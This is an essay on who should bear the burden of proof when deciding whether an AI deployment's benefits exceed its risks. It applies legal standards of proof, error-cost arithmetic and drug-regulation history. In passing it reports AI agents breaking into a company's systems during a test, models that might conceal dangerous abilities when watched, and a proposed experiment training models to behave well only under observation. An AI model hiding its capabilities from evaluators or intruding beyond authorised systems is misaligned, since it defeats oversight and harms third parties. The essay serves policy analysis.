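# The burden of proof in deciding whether an AI deployment's benefits exceed its risks

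## What a burden of proof is in a deployment decision

A burden of proof is the duty to establish a claim, and it decides who loses when the evidence is insufficient. Lawyers developed the idea for trials, and safety regulators use it for products such as nuclear reactors. People who work on AI policy now argue about how to apply it to AI. Before an AI system is deployed, either the developer that wants to deploy it has to show that the deployment is acceptable, or someone else, usually a government, has to show that it isn't. Deployment here means use by the public, by selected customers or inside the developer's own company. Who carries the burden hardly matters when the evidence is overwhelming, but evidence about the most capable AI models rarely is.

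OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026, when it wanted to release a model called Astra but its tests had not settled how dangerous the model was. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, a level that none of its earlier models had reached. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy on dangerous capabilities, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and kept testing.

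By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical capability threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, among other things, the model had built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. In the same document, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. On a set of jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later, OpenAI approved the deployment and explained its decision in *Safety overview* (2026).

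Is 91.5% good enough? Refusals are only one layer of the safeguards, so the other 8.5% of requests would not all have succeeded in practice. Still, the number can't answer the question by itself. Someone who wanted an improvement on the last model would be satisfied, and someone who wanted near-certainty would not. A rule for such decisions has to fix four things:

1. **Who must prove.** For Astra it was OpenAI, under its own policy, and OpenAI also judged whether it had succeeded.
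2. **What that party must prove.** In August the claim at issue was that Astra lacked Critical capability. In September it was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".
3. **To what standard.** "Rule out" is a demanding standard. "Sufficiently" could be demanding or lax, and an outsider has no easy way to tell which.
4. **What happens if the proof fails.** This is the default. In August it was tighter controls and a partial pause, well short of cancelling the model.

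The default need not be refusal, and developers have variously released models with extra protections, restricted access to them, and cancelled releases. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse because it had not determined whether the model needed them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the same reason in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that the company was not certain of the danger but had not ruled it out. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work. Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra 6.1 after internal testing, according to Ayobami's *OpenAI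 cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

### Producing evidence and proving the claim

"Burden of proof" has long had two meanings. One is the duty to gather and supply evidence, which lawyers call the burden of production. The other is the duty to convince the decision-maker, which they call the burden of persuasion, or the burden of proof in the strict sense.

Two American injury claims show why the difference matters. Andrew Ondecko, who had worked as a coal miner for 31 years, applied for disability benefits for black lung disease. The judge found the two sides' evidence equally good and ruled for him under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, which gave ties to the claimant. A widow won her claim over her husband's death in the same way. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*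 (1994). It held that federal law put the burden of proof on the party seeking benefits and that this meant the burden of persuasion, so the same evenly balanced evidence now required the claimant to lose.

The burden of producing evidence and the burden of proving the case can fall on different parties, even on a single issue. *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a summary of criminal evidence law, gives the example of self-defence: in some jurisdictions the accused must first produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. An AI law could similarly require a developer to hand over its test results but leave a regulator to prove that the model is too dangerous. If the law instead required the developer to prove its case, handing over the results would not necessarily be enough.

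### How strong the evidence must be

American courts use three standards of proof. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *1.6 Burden of Proof—Preponderance of the Evidence*, a preponderance of the evidence means that a claim is "more probably true than not true". Under its *1.7 Burden of Proof—Clear and Convincing Evidence*, clear and convincing evidence leaves a firm belief that the claim is highly probable. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, is meant to exclude wrongful convictions as far as possible, but it does not require proof beyond all doubt.

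The choice of a standard of proof affects who suffers from mistakes. The U.S. Supreme Court explained this in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), where a state wanted to commit a man to a mental hospital indefinitely because psychiatrists thought he was probably dangerous. A preponderance standard would have split the risk of error about equally between the man and the state, which the justices thought unfair because he stood to lose his liberty. But they also declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric prediction is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove future dangerousness to that standard.

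Predictions about AI models have the same difficulty. A regulator who had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a model will cause a catastrophe would almost always lose, and so would a developer who had to prove to the same standard that it never will. If the standard is high enough, the side with the burden of proof loses every case and the evidence hardly matters.

When a statute names no standard, American civil courts normally require proof by a preponderance of the evidence. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), workers in an overtime dispute argued that their employer should face a higher standard, partly because it controlled much of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Legislators can specify a standard and vary it by issue. Under North Carolina's *NCGS Chapter 150B*, someone who contests a state agency's decision ordinarily has to prove the facts by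 a preponderance, but an agency that fines someone has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person committed the violation.

An AI law that sets a risk limit but no standard of proof could allow a deployment whose estimated risk is far above the limit. Suppose a developer must show that the yearly risk of some disaster is no more than 1 in 100,000. An auditor (an outside party that examines the developer's evidence) thinks it 60% likely that the risk is exactly 1 in 100,000, and 40% likely that the tests missed something and the risk is 1 in 1,000. Under a preponderance standard, the developer wins because 60% is more than half. But the auditor's overall estimate of the risk is 0.6 × 0.00001 + 0.4 × 0.001, or about 1 in 2,500, roughly forty times the limit. At 90% confidence the overall risk is still about eleven times the limit, and at 99% about twice. For rare disasters, then,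 a strict limit does little good if the standard of proof is loose.

Companies rarely state a standard in these terms in their policies, but they apply one anyway. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stricter protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold, so uncertainty alone was enough to trigger them. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of a higher biological threshold, functionally replacing rare expert talent, and went ahead with biological safeguards it had already used. Although the two thresholds differ, the second case shows a developer deciding for itself how much doubt is acceptable when it finds a model "below the threshold".

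### What the claim can be

"Safe enough to release" can mean several things, and the choice of meaning can matter as much as who has to prove it.

One version of the burden is to show that the risk is below a threshold fixed in advance. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set such thresholds and developers show that they meet them. It gives 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative threshold for each of two risks, AI-enabled biological weapons and widespread loss of control over AI. The paper borrows this model from fields like nuclear power, where developers must show that a reactor design's expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years.

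Another version is that the benefits exceed the risks. Write *p* for the yearly chance of a disaster, *L* for the loss if it happens, *B* for the yearly benefit of the system and *T* for the threshold. The two claims are then:

- threshold: *p* < *T*
- balance: *B* > *p* × *L*

Because the threshold claim does not include *B*, a useless chatbot that answers every request with the same polite refusal easily meets it. The balance claim, in turn, omits *T*. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people, which amounts to 10 expected deaths a year. If it also saves 500 lives a year through better medicine, it passes the balance test, even though its risk is a hundred times the limit that Wasil and colleagues use as an example.

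Thresholds can also account for the size of the loss. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes stating limits for misuse as expected harm, which includes *L* but still leaves out *B*. A regulator may well consider what society gains from AI in general when choosing the limit, but once the limit is fixed, a developer can't get permission for more risk by showing more benefit.

Some developers want both a fixed risk threshold and the freedom to weigh benefits against risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which requires a deployed model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The company adds that the expected benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". It gives a sensible example,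 in which it might release a model to certain trusted parties despite the risk of cyber misuse. But a threshold doesn't bind a developer that may switch to weighing benefits against risks after seeing its results.

A rule can also depend on whether a risk is *unreasonable*. Judging that usually means considering the benefits and whether an affordable precaution would have reduced the danger. Reviewers who agree on every number can still disagree about what is reasonable, so neither side can easily know in advance what it has to show.

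The claim can also be that harm is *imminent*. The government usually has to prove this when it wants to stop something. A regulator would probably fail to stop the invented system above, even after proving the 1 in 1,000 risk beyond any doubt, because nobody could show that the accident was about to happen.

### Who knows what, and who gains

The developer knows the most about its model because it has the model itself, the training records and the test results. Major developers also carry out their own risk assessments before release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But the developer also earns the revenue from deployment. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), employees of both companies said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may hold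 back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Both replies may be sincere, but developers have the most to gain from a decision to deploy.

A regulator, the public body with power over the deployment, knows what developers disclose and what its own testers can find. It has no revenue at stake, and its officials are more likely to be blamed for a disaster they allowed than for a benefit they delayed. However, a government that wants its own AI industry to win has a reason to favor deployment. An auditor knows what its access lets it see. Its reputation depends on catching problems, but if the developer chooses and pays it, its next contract may depend on not being too difficult.

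Users know how useful the system is to them but little about its dangers. They get most of the direct benefit, and they are also inconvenienced by safeguards. OpenAI, for example, warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A few users are attackers, who gain from weak safeguards.

Third parties affected by an AI system never chose to use it, typically know the least about it, and may gain nothing from it. In 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills attributes the break-in to unreleased models, so a rule that applied only at public release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

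### Three ways of answering the four questions

Under a strong precautionary rule, the developer must show that a serious possible harm is under control, and deployment is restricted by default until it does. Weaker versions leave the burden on the regulator but lower the standard of proof, so the regulator may act on a credible threat before scientists have established the harm.

In cost-benefit analysis, the claim to be proved is that expected gains exceed expected losses on a single scale, and best estimates are usually enough to establish it. The method does not determine who must prove the claim or what happens when the totals are too uncertain to compare, so lawmakers have to decide both separately.

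In the safety-case approach, the developer must present a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. In *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), this involves showing that risk falls below an acceptable threshold. If the argument doesn't convince a reviewer, the developer may not proceed with that use.

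## Reasons for placing the burden on the developer or on the regulator

Whoever decides on a deployment can err by approving an unacceptable system or by blocking an acceptable one. The seriousness of each mistake determines how strong the evidence should be, but who should have to collect that evidence depends more on who has access to it, what it costs to gather, and how the duty changes people's behavior.

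### The costs of the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that a deployment is unacceptable. This differs from the yearly chance of a disaster. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year would make a model unacceptable, for example, *p* is the probability that the model creates a risk that high. Let *H* be the loss from wrongly approving a deployment, and let *B* now be the loss from wrongly blocking one.

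Approval is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *p* × *H*. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Approval is the better choice when

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

Rearranging this gives the rule. Approve only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

When *H* equals *B*, the right-hand side is one half, and the decision-maker should approve any deployment that is more likely than not to be acceptable. When *H* is 99 times *B*, the right-hand side is 1/100, so *p* must be below 1% for approval. An auditor who is 97% confident that a model is acceptable would approve it in the first case and block it in the second, on the same evidence.

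The rule also determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. At *p* = 50%, the decision-maker should block if *H* is larger than *B* and approve if *B* is larger. So the developer should carry the burden of proof, in the strict sense, whenever wrongly approving a deployment would be worse than wrongly blocking it.

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) criticizes lawyers for paying so little attention to the harm that wrong decisions cause. A sensible doctor deciding whether to operate considers how much surgery would help a sick patient and how much it would hurt a healthy one, not just whether the patient is more than 50% likely to have the disease. Similarly, a licensing examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary driver. A drug that helps fewer than half of its users may still deserve approval if it helps those users dramatically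 and has mild side effects.

The preponderance standard (more likely than not) is right for such decisions only when wrongly allowing a deployment and wrongly blocking one would be equally harmful. In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2013), Kaplow points out that the two harms can differ by orders of magnitude, and that either can be the larger. A regulator may be right to refuse a nuclear plant a license because of a small probability of disaster. If wrongly blocking an activity would be by far the worse mistake, even strong evidence that the activity is harmful may not justify blocking it.

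Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, gives the example of an anti-nausea drug that may cause birth defects. The drug brings benefits worth $300 million, but if it is harmful it also does $1 billion of damage. Removing a safe drug from the market therefore costs $300 million, while keeping a harmful one costs a net $700 million because patients still get relief from nausea. The probability of harm above which the drug should be removed is 300/(300 + 700), or 30%.

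Page then imagines 1,000 cases with the same stakes. In 300 of them the evidence suggests a 10% probability of harm, in 500 it suggests 40%, and in 200 it suggests 80%. A 30% threshold blocks the last two groups, and a 50% threshold blocks only the last. Page counts the expected mistakes under the 30% threshold, and the same arithmetic gives the figures for 50%:

| Block if the probability of harm is above | Harmless drugs blocked | Harmful drugs approved | Total cost of mistakes |
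|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 340 | 30 | $123 billion |
| 50% | 40 | 230 | $173 billion |

The 30% threshold produces 100 more mistakes but costs $50 billion less. It blocks about eleven harmless drugs for every harmful one it lets through, a ratio that would look terrible in news coverage. People often criticize cautious regulators by counting the good products they have held up, but that count can't show that a regulator is too cautious unless the critic also estimates the cost of letting more harmful products through.

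People disagree wildly about *H* and *B* for AI. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay that argues for putting the burden on AI developers, compares the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity with getting safe AI a few years or decades earlier. With these stakes, the threshold is close to zero. But if *H* has no upper limit, the threshold is exactly zero, and a regulator would have to block even a translation app because nobody can completely exclude a catastrophe. The rule is therefore useful only with finite estimates for a particular system. The benefit of getting safe AI earlier could also be large, since a great many people could die during decades without better medicine.

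### Who should gather the evidence

The error-cost rule takes the evidence as given, and Kaplow sets aside the question of who must produce it. According to *Allocation of Burdens* (2018), American law assigns burdens based on policy, possession of the evidence and probabilities. Courts don't ordinarily make a party prove facts that only its opponent can know.

*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) models two of these factors, possession and probabilities. It uses "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production. In the model, the party with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favorable, and the other party presents nothing. The expected cost of burdening a party is therefore that party's cost of presenting the evidence multiplied by the probability that the evidence favors that party.

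Suppose a developer can document a model's safety for $1 million, while a regulator working from outside would need $10 million to document its dangers. If 80% of models are acceptable, placing the burden on the developer costs an average of $0.8 million per model, and placing it on the regulator costs $2 million. If 95% are acceptable, the developer's burden costs $0.95 million and the regulator's only $0.5 million, because the regulator has to document dangers for just 5% of models. With these costs, placing the burden on the regulator is cheaper whenever fewer than 1 in 11 models are unacceptable.

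This is a good reason not to demand a safety dossier for every piece of ordinary software. It's a weaker reason to exempt the most capable AI models, because Hay and Spier assume that both sides already know what the evidence contains. A regulator who doesn't know which models are dangerous has to examine the safe ones too, at $10 million each. Their analysis also covers only the cost of presenting evidence, and for a system that might cause a catastrophe, the harm from a wrong decision matters far more.

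Hay and Spier also explain why the burden of production doesn't follow from the standard of proof. Suppose a court knows that a defendant has a videotape that would settle the case. If the defendant withholds the tape despite expecting to lose without it, the court can conclude that the tape is damaging, whether the standard is 1% or 99%. A regulator could draw the same conclusion about a safety test result that a developer refused to share, but not if the developer had never run the test.

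### Why the developer

The argument from information has a long history in law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden take it from Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In 1995 the court refused New Zealand's request to resume its case against French nuclear testing. Weeramantry dissented, arguing that when an activity threatens irreversible damage, the burden should fall on the party behind it, because that party may hold most of the information about the danger. Druzin and colleagues apply this to AI developers, though they acknowledge that reversing the burden doesn't yet have enough support in international law.

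Nobody, including the developer, fully understands why a large model behaves as it does. The argument that developers know more about their systems also mainly supports a burden of production, which is a duty to supply evidence. A law can place that duty on the developer without also giving it the burden of proof.

A second argument is that the developer can reduce the risk. It can retrain the model, add safeguards or release it to fewer people, while a regulator can mostly just permit, restrict or forbid its deployment. A developer that has to prove its case therefore has a reason to make the model safer. If the regulator has to prove danger instead, the developer may benefit from running fewer tests, since the results could be used against it. Parisi, Pi and Guerra similarly argue in *Access to Evidence in Private International Law* that, for accidents, the burden of proof can affect how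 much potential injurers invest beforehand in producing better evidence. For an AI company, such investments would include keeping detailed logs and building better tests.

Incentives can also favor placing the burden on the regulator. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute concerns one party's behavior, putting the burden on the other party has the greatest effect on that behavior. This might hold for AI because, if proof is expensive, a careful developer that bears the burden has to pay for it even though its model is fine, which reduces the reward for being careful. But Sanchirico studies litigation, which influences people through the prospect of winning or losing later. A regulator's decision before deployment can itself prevent harm, so getting it right matters more than it would in a lawsuit about the past.

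The developer earns the revenue from a deployment, while strangers may suffer most of the harm, so it seems fair that the developer should pay for the evidence. But the same profit motive is a reason to distrust the evidence a developer supplies. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares the AI industry's conflict of interest with that of tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. Placing the burden on the developer therefore does little good unless someone independent checks the evidence.

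The "affirmative safety" proposal from Wasil and colleagues is meant to address this by having the regulator set the limits, which are stricter for graver dangers. Besides the 1 in 100,000 for the gravest risks, the examples include 1 in 10,000 for a major threat from misinformation and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. A company could not choose its own limit or decide for itself that it had met it.

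*Shifting the burden of proof* also argues that some evaluators treat an AI model as safe by default if they find nothing wrong, which is reasonable only if they would probably have found a problem had there been one. They may have too little time, money or access, and a model might conceal its dangerous tendencies during testing. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety when the tests are likely to miss the danger, so placing the burden on the regulator in effect approves whatever the tests overlook.

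### Why the regulator

The policy analyst Adam Thierer is the best-known defender of "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try out new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them has to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Defenders of this view think society can handle most problems as they appear. Their argument is partly about liberty, since free people don't normally need an official's permission to make or sell something. They also argue that nobody can foresee all the uses of a general technology, so a regulator who demands proof in advance will block many benefits that applicants didn't anticipate.

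Fixing problems after release has worked well for a lot of software, where a bad release annoys people for a week. The case for it is much weaker when the first serious failure could be irreversible. A developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, though it can withdraw one that runs on its own servers.

Placing the burden of proof on the government also makes it harder for officials to abuse their power. Kaplow suggests that concern about such abuse may help explain why criminal courts demand such strong proof, and argues that it can also apply to civil cases that the government brings. If an AI company had to prove its product safe, an official who disliked the company could simply declare its evidence unconvincing. If the government has to prove danger, it must at least give reasons that a court can examine. Published standards and a right of appeal would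 give a developer some protection even if it had the burden, though probably less.

One reason to place the burden on the regulator is that it is hard to prove a negative. A regulator needs only one successful demonstration to show that a model can help someone build a weapon, whereas a developer trying to show that it can't has to account for every request anyone might make. Druzin and colleagues report that the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, complained that a proposed AI safety law in California would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The complaint has some force when a regulator can't say what evidence would disprove the threat, but less when the developer must address a defined danger with an agreed test. Some dangers are also just as hard to prove as to disprove. For example, a regulator may never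 get a successful demonstration from a model that hides what it can do.

A more practical concern is that the burden raises the cost of entry. Suppose that an adequate safety argument costs $20 million. That is 0.1% of yearly revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but half of a start-up's $40 million. Large firms may therefore welcome a burden that their smaller competitors can't afford. Kaplow notes that application costs keep out anyone who doesn't expect a large enough benefit, and that the prospect of refusal can discourage investment long before anyone applies. These losses are easy to overlook because regulators don't see the applications that people decided not to make.

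A law can reduce this problem by covering only the most dangerous systems. Wasil and colleagues intend their proposal for highly capable AI that poses risks to society. Companies that build such systems already spend heavily. The start-ups most at risk would be the few that try to compete at the frontier.

Finally, a careful developer that waits for approval may fall behind a less careful rival, perhaps in another country. Some developers allow for this in their own policies. The error-cost rule helps show when this argument works. Suppose that *H* is 99 times *B*, but a rival will soon release a similar model, so blocking prevents only a tenth of the harm. If only the harm changes, *H* falls to 9.9 times *B* and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%, which strengthens the case for approval. But the rival's model would also supply most of the benefits, and if *B* also falls by nine-tenths,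 the threshold returns to 1%.

A developer that cites a rival to justify deployment also has to argue that the rival's model would be more dangerous than its own, or that it matters who gets the benefits. Either may be true, but every company in a race can say the same about the others, so a regulator shouldn't accept either claim without evidence.

### Is a duty to prove safety really a ban?

Critics of placing the burden on the developer often argue that a law requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban on all releases, because nobody knows how to prove that a large AI model is safe.

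Some versions of the proposal do come close to this. Druzin and colleagues want to keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their potential adverse effects, which no developer of a large model could honestly claim to do. *Shifting the burden of proof* describes research into what evidence would show safety beyond a reasonable doubt. It acknowledges that there are no concrete answers yet and recommends caution until there are.

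The usual reply is that the developer only has to meet a stated standard of evidence, and that no sensible standard requires certainty. The limits Wasil and colleagues suggest, for example, are low but not zero. Kaplow remarks that if proof beyond a reasonable doubt meant 95% confidence, prosecutors could meet it in many cases, but that a requirement of 99% or 99.99% would be prohibitive in most.

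That remark is awkward for anyone who thinks that *H* is 99 times *B*, because the resulting standard is exactly 99%. Under Kaplow's analysis, whether a developer can meet that standard depends on how common unacceptable models are before testing and how well the test separates them from acceptable ones.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 models of some type are unacceptable, and a test passes 10 of those along with all 1,900 acceptable models. A model that passes has a *p* of 10/1,910, or about 0.5%, which meets the 1% threshold. If the test passes 30 of the unacceptable models instead, *p* is about 1.6%, which is above the threshold. If half of all models are unacceptable, the test has to catch about 99% of them for *p* to meet the threshold. The standard is demanding in all these cases, but a good enough test can meet it.

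For some dangers, though, nobody knows how many bad models a test would miss. Wasil and colleagues describe an experiment that could help. Researchers would train some models to follow instructions only when they think someone is watching, mix them with honest models that give the same answers, and see whether a developer's tools could tell them apart by examining their internal workings. This would give only a rough estimate of how often the tools fail, because a model that became deceptive by accident might look different from one trained to deceive. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which detailed study of a model's internal workings had meaningfully strengthened an argument for its safety.

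I think critics are right that a duty to prove safety could therefore stop some releases, at least until the tests improve.

 

Placing the burden on the developer can keep a model unreleased because its risks are poorly understood. Whether that is a flaw depends on the stakes. If a wrong approval would do 99 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, and the developer can't get the probability that the risks exceed the benefits below 1%, then the model should stay unreleased. Moving the burden to the regulator wouldn't make the model any better understood. If 99 is an exaggeration, the standard of proof should be lower, but the developer can still have to meet it.

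A developer that can't justify a full release can also ask for a smaller one. If giving the model only to vetted customers, with close monitoring, reduces *H* from 99 times *B* to 9 times *B*, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. An auditor who is 97% confident in the model could then approve the smaller release.

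## How the evidence required changes when the company must prove its case

Regulators have decades of experience with placing the burden of proof on companies and with bearing it themselves, though mostly for products other than AI. In the United States, a company must prove that a new drug works before selling it, but for forty years the government had to prove that an industrial chemical was dangerous before restricting it. The two systems also differ in who pays for studies and what happens to a product nobody has studied.

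| Regime | Who must prove what | Who pays for studies | If the data are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, US since 1962 | The maker: that the drug works and its benefits outweigh its risks | The maker | No sale |
| Devices resembling older ones, US since 1976 | The maker: that the device is similar enough to one already on the market | The maker | No sale by this route, but the older device may never have had a trial |
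| Industrial chemicals, US 1976–2016 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA): that the chemical poses an unreasonable risk | Mostly the government | Sale continues |
| Industrial chemicals, US since 2016 | The EPA, but with more power to demand data | Companies, when the EPA orders tests | New chemicals wait or face limits, and old ones stay on sale |
| Industrial chemicals, EU since 2007 | Companies supply data, but authorities usually have to justify a ban | Companies | No sale |
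| Workplace exposures, US since 1980 | The workplace safety agency: that the risk is significant | Mostly the government | The old limit stays |

### Drugs

Under a 1938 law, an American drug maker sent evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug and to prove that the drug worked.

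The 1962 drug rules were an odd response to a safety disaster because they required proof of effectiveness. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, a critique of the FDA, quotes two drug researchers who believe the rules would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. Even if they are right, the rules changed what every other drug maker had to show.

The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that this means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could responsibly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. Patients often recover on their own, or feel better because they expect to, so a trial normally compares people who take the drug with similar people who don't. Researchers usually assign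 patients to the two groups at random and decide in advance which outcome they will use to judge the drug.

Chance results in a trial can still lead the FDA to approve an ineffective drug (a Type I error) or reject an effective one (a Type II error). Companies normally design a trial so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. They then recruit enough patients to give an effective drug a good chance of passing, often 80% or 90%.

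For decades the FDA generally required two successful trials. Prasad and Makary (2026) give the statistical reason in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*: an ineffective drug passes one trial by chance 250 times in 10,000, but passes two only about 6 times. That calculation covers only chance, however. If both trials compare the drug with an outdated treatment, both can mislead in the same direction. The FDA accordingly notes that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones.

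Prasad and Makary, who were senior FDA officials, announced in their article that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. They estimated that a single pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. Congress had allowed the one-trial route in 1997, and the FDA was already using it often. According to BioPharma Dive, more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had only one pivotal trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on one study.

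The FDA followed the announcement with draft guidance in June 2026. Drug makers still have to prove effectiveness, but Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. A regulator can therefore make a company's burden of proof much lighter without shifting it to anyone else, by changing how much evidence it expects by default. In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, Patricia Zettler, an expert on FDA law, said that critics already thought the agency relied on single trials too often.

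### How many bad drugs should pass?

The usual 2.5% limit applies to both a drug for a mild illness and one for a cancer that kills most patients within a year. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the limit would be if regulators chose it to minimize expected harm to patients.

An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), shows how the calculation works. It measures harm per patient on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). The harm from approving an ineffective drug is 0.07, the average burden of side effects from medical treatment in the United States. The harm from rejecting an effective drug is the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The model also counts harm during the trial, when some volunteers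 take an ineffective drug or everyone else waits for an effective one. It assumes that half of the drugs work, then finds the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best chance of passing for an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
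| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the FDA's usual limit is about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and about two times too lax for prostate cancer.

These percentages give the chance that a useless drug passes. A standard of proof instead limits the chance that a drug which passed is useless, and the error-cost rule sets that limit. If wrongly blocking a pancreatic cancer drug causes a loss of 0.71 and wrongly approving one causes a loss of 0.07, a regulator should approve the drug unless the chance that it is useless exceeds 0.71/0.78, or 91%. For prostate cancer, the limit is 42%.

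When few candidate drugs work, the share of approved drugs that are useless can also be much higher than the error rate. If half of the candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer work, a 27.9% error rate means that about 22% of the approved drugs are useless. If only one in ten works, about 72% are. The FDA similarly warns in its draft guidance that even a 2.5% error rate may be too lax for a drug that was unlikely to work.

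The pancreatic cancer result is probably too generous. The model counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm from a wrong rejection, as if every effective drug were a cure, but many cancer drugs add only months of life. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden, the severity figure would fall to 0.07. For a viral pneumonia with that severity and a similarly small number of patients, the 2015 paper's best error rate is 4.5%, which is still looser than 2.5% but far stricter than 27.9%. The principle that the standard should vary with the stakes is therefore much better supported than any particular error rate.

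### What the drug rules cost and what they caught

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of how much the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs. American companies introduced about 40 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) a year before 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman modeled the earlier drug market to estimate how many they would have introduced without the law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), his model predicted 41 a year.

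Some of the missing drugs would have helped people. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while British patients kept getting new ones.

But Peltzman's gap is an upper estimate of the harm. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, where the rules were looser, so regulation can't explain all of the American decline. Counting new drugs also treats the absence of a useless drug as a loss. By 1984, the FDA's review of drugs from before 1962 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, and many of them had been on sale for decades. That is evidence against Peltzman's argument that useless drugs weren't much of a problem because doctors soon stopped prescribing them.

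*Peltzman Revisited* looks at more recent changes. After 2017 the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs, more manufacturers entered the market, and prices fell. Cheaper copies gave companies less reason to invent drugs, but consumers gained more than they lost. The paper also finds unprecedented net benefits from accelerated vaccine approval in 2020. Neither case shows what would happen if companies no longer had to prove effectiveness. Vaccine makers in 2020 still ran controlled trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, and the government mainly cut waiting time.

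The drug rules also miss some harms. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist and colleagues later estimated it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A trial large enough to show that a painkiller relieves pain can be far too small or too short to reveal this kind of side effect.

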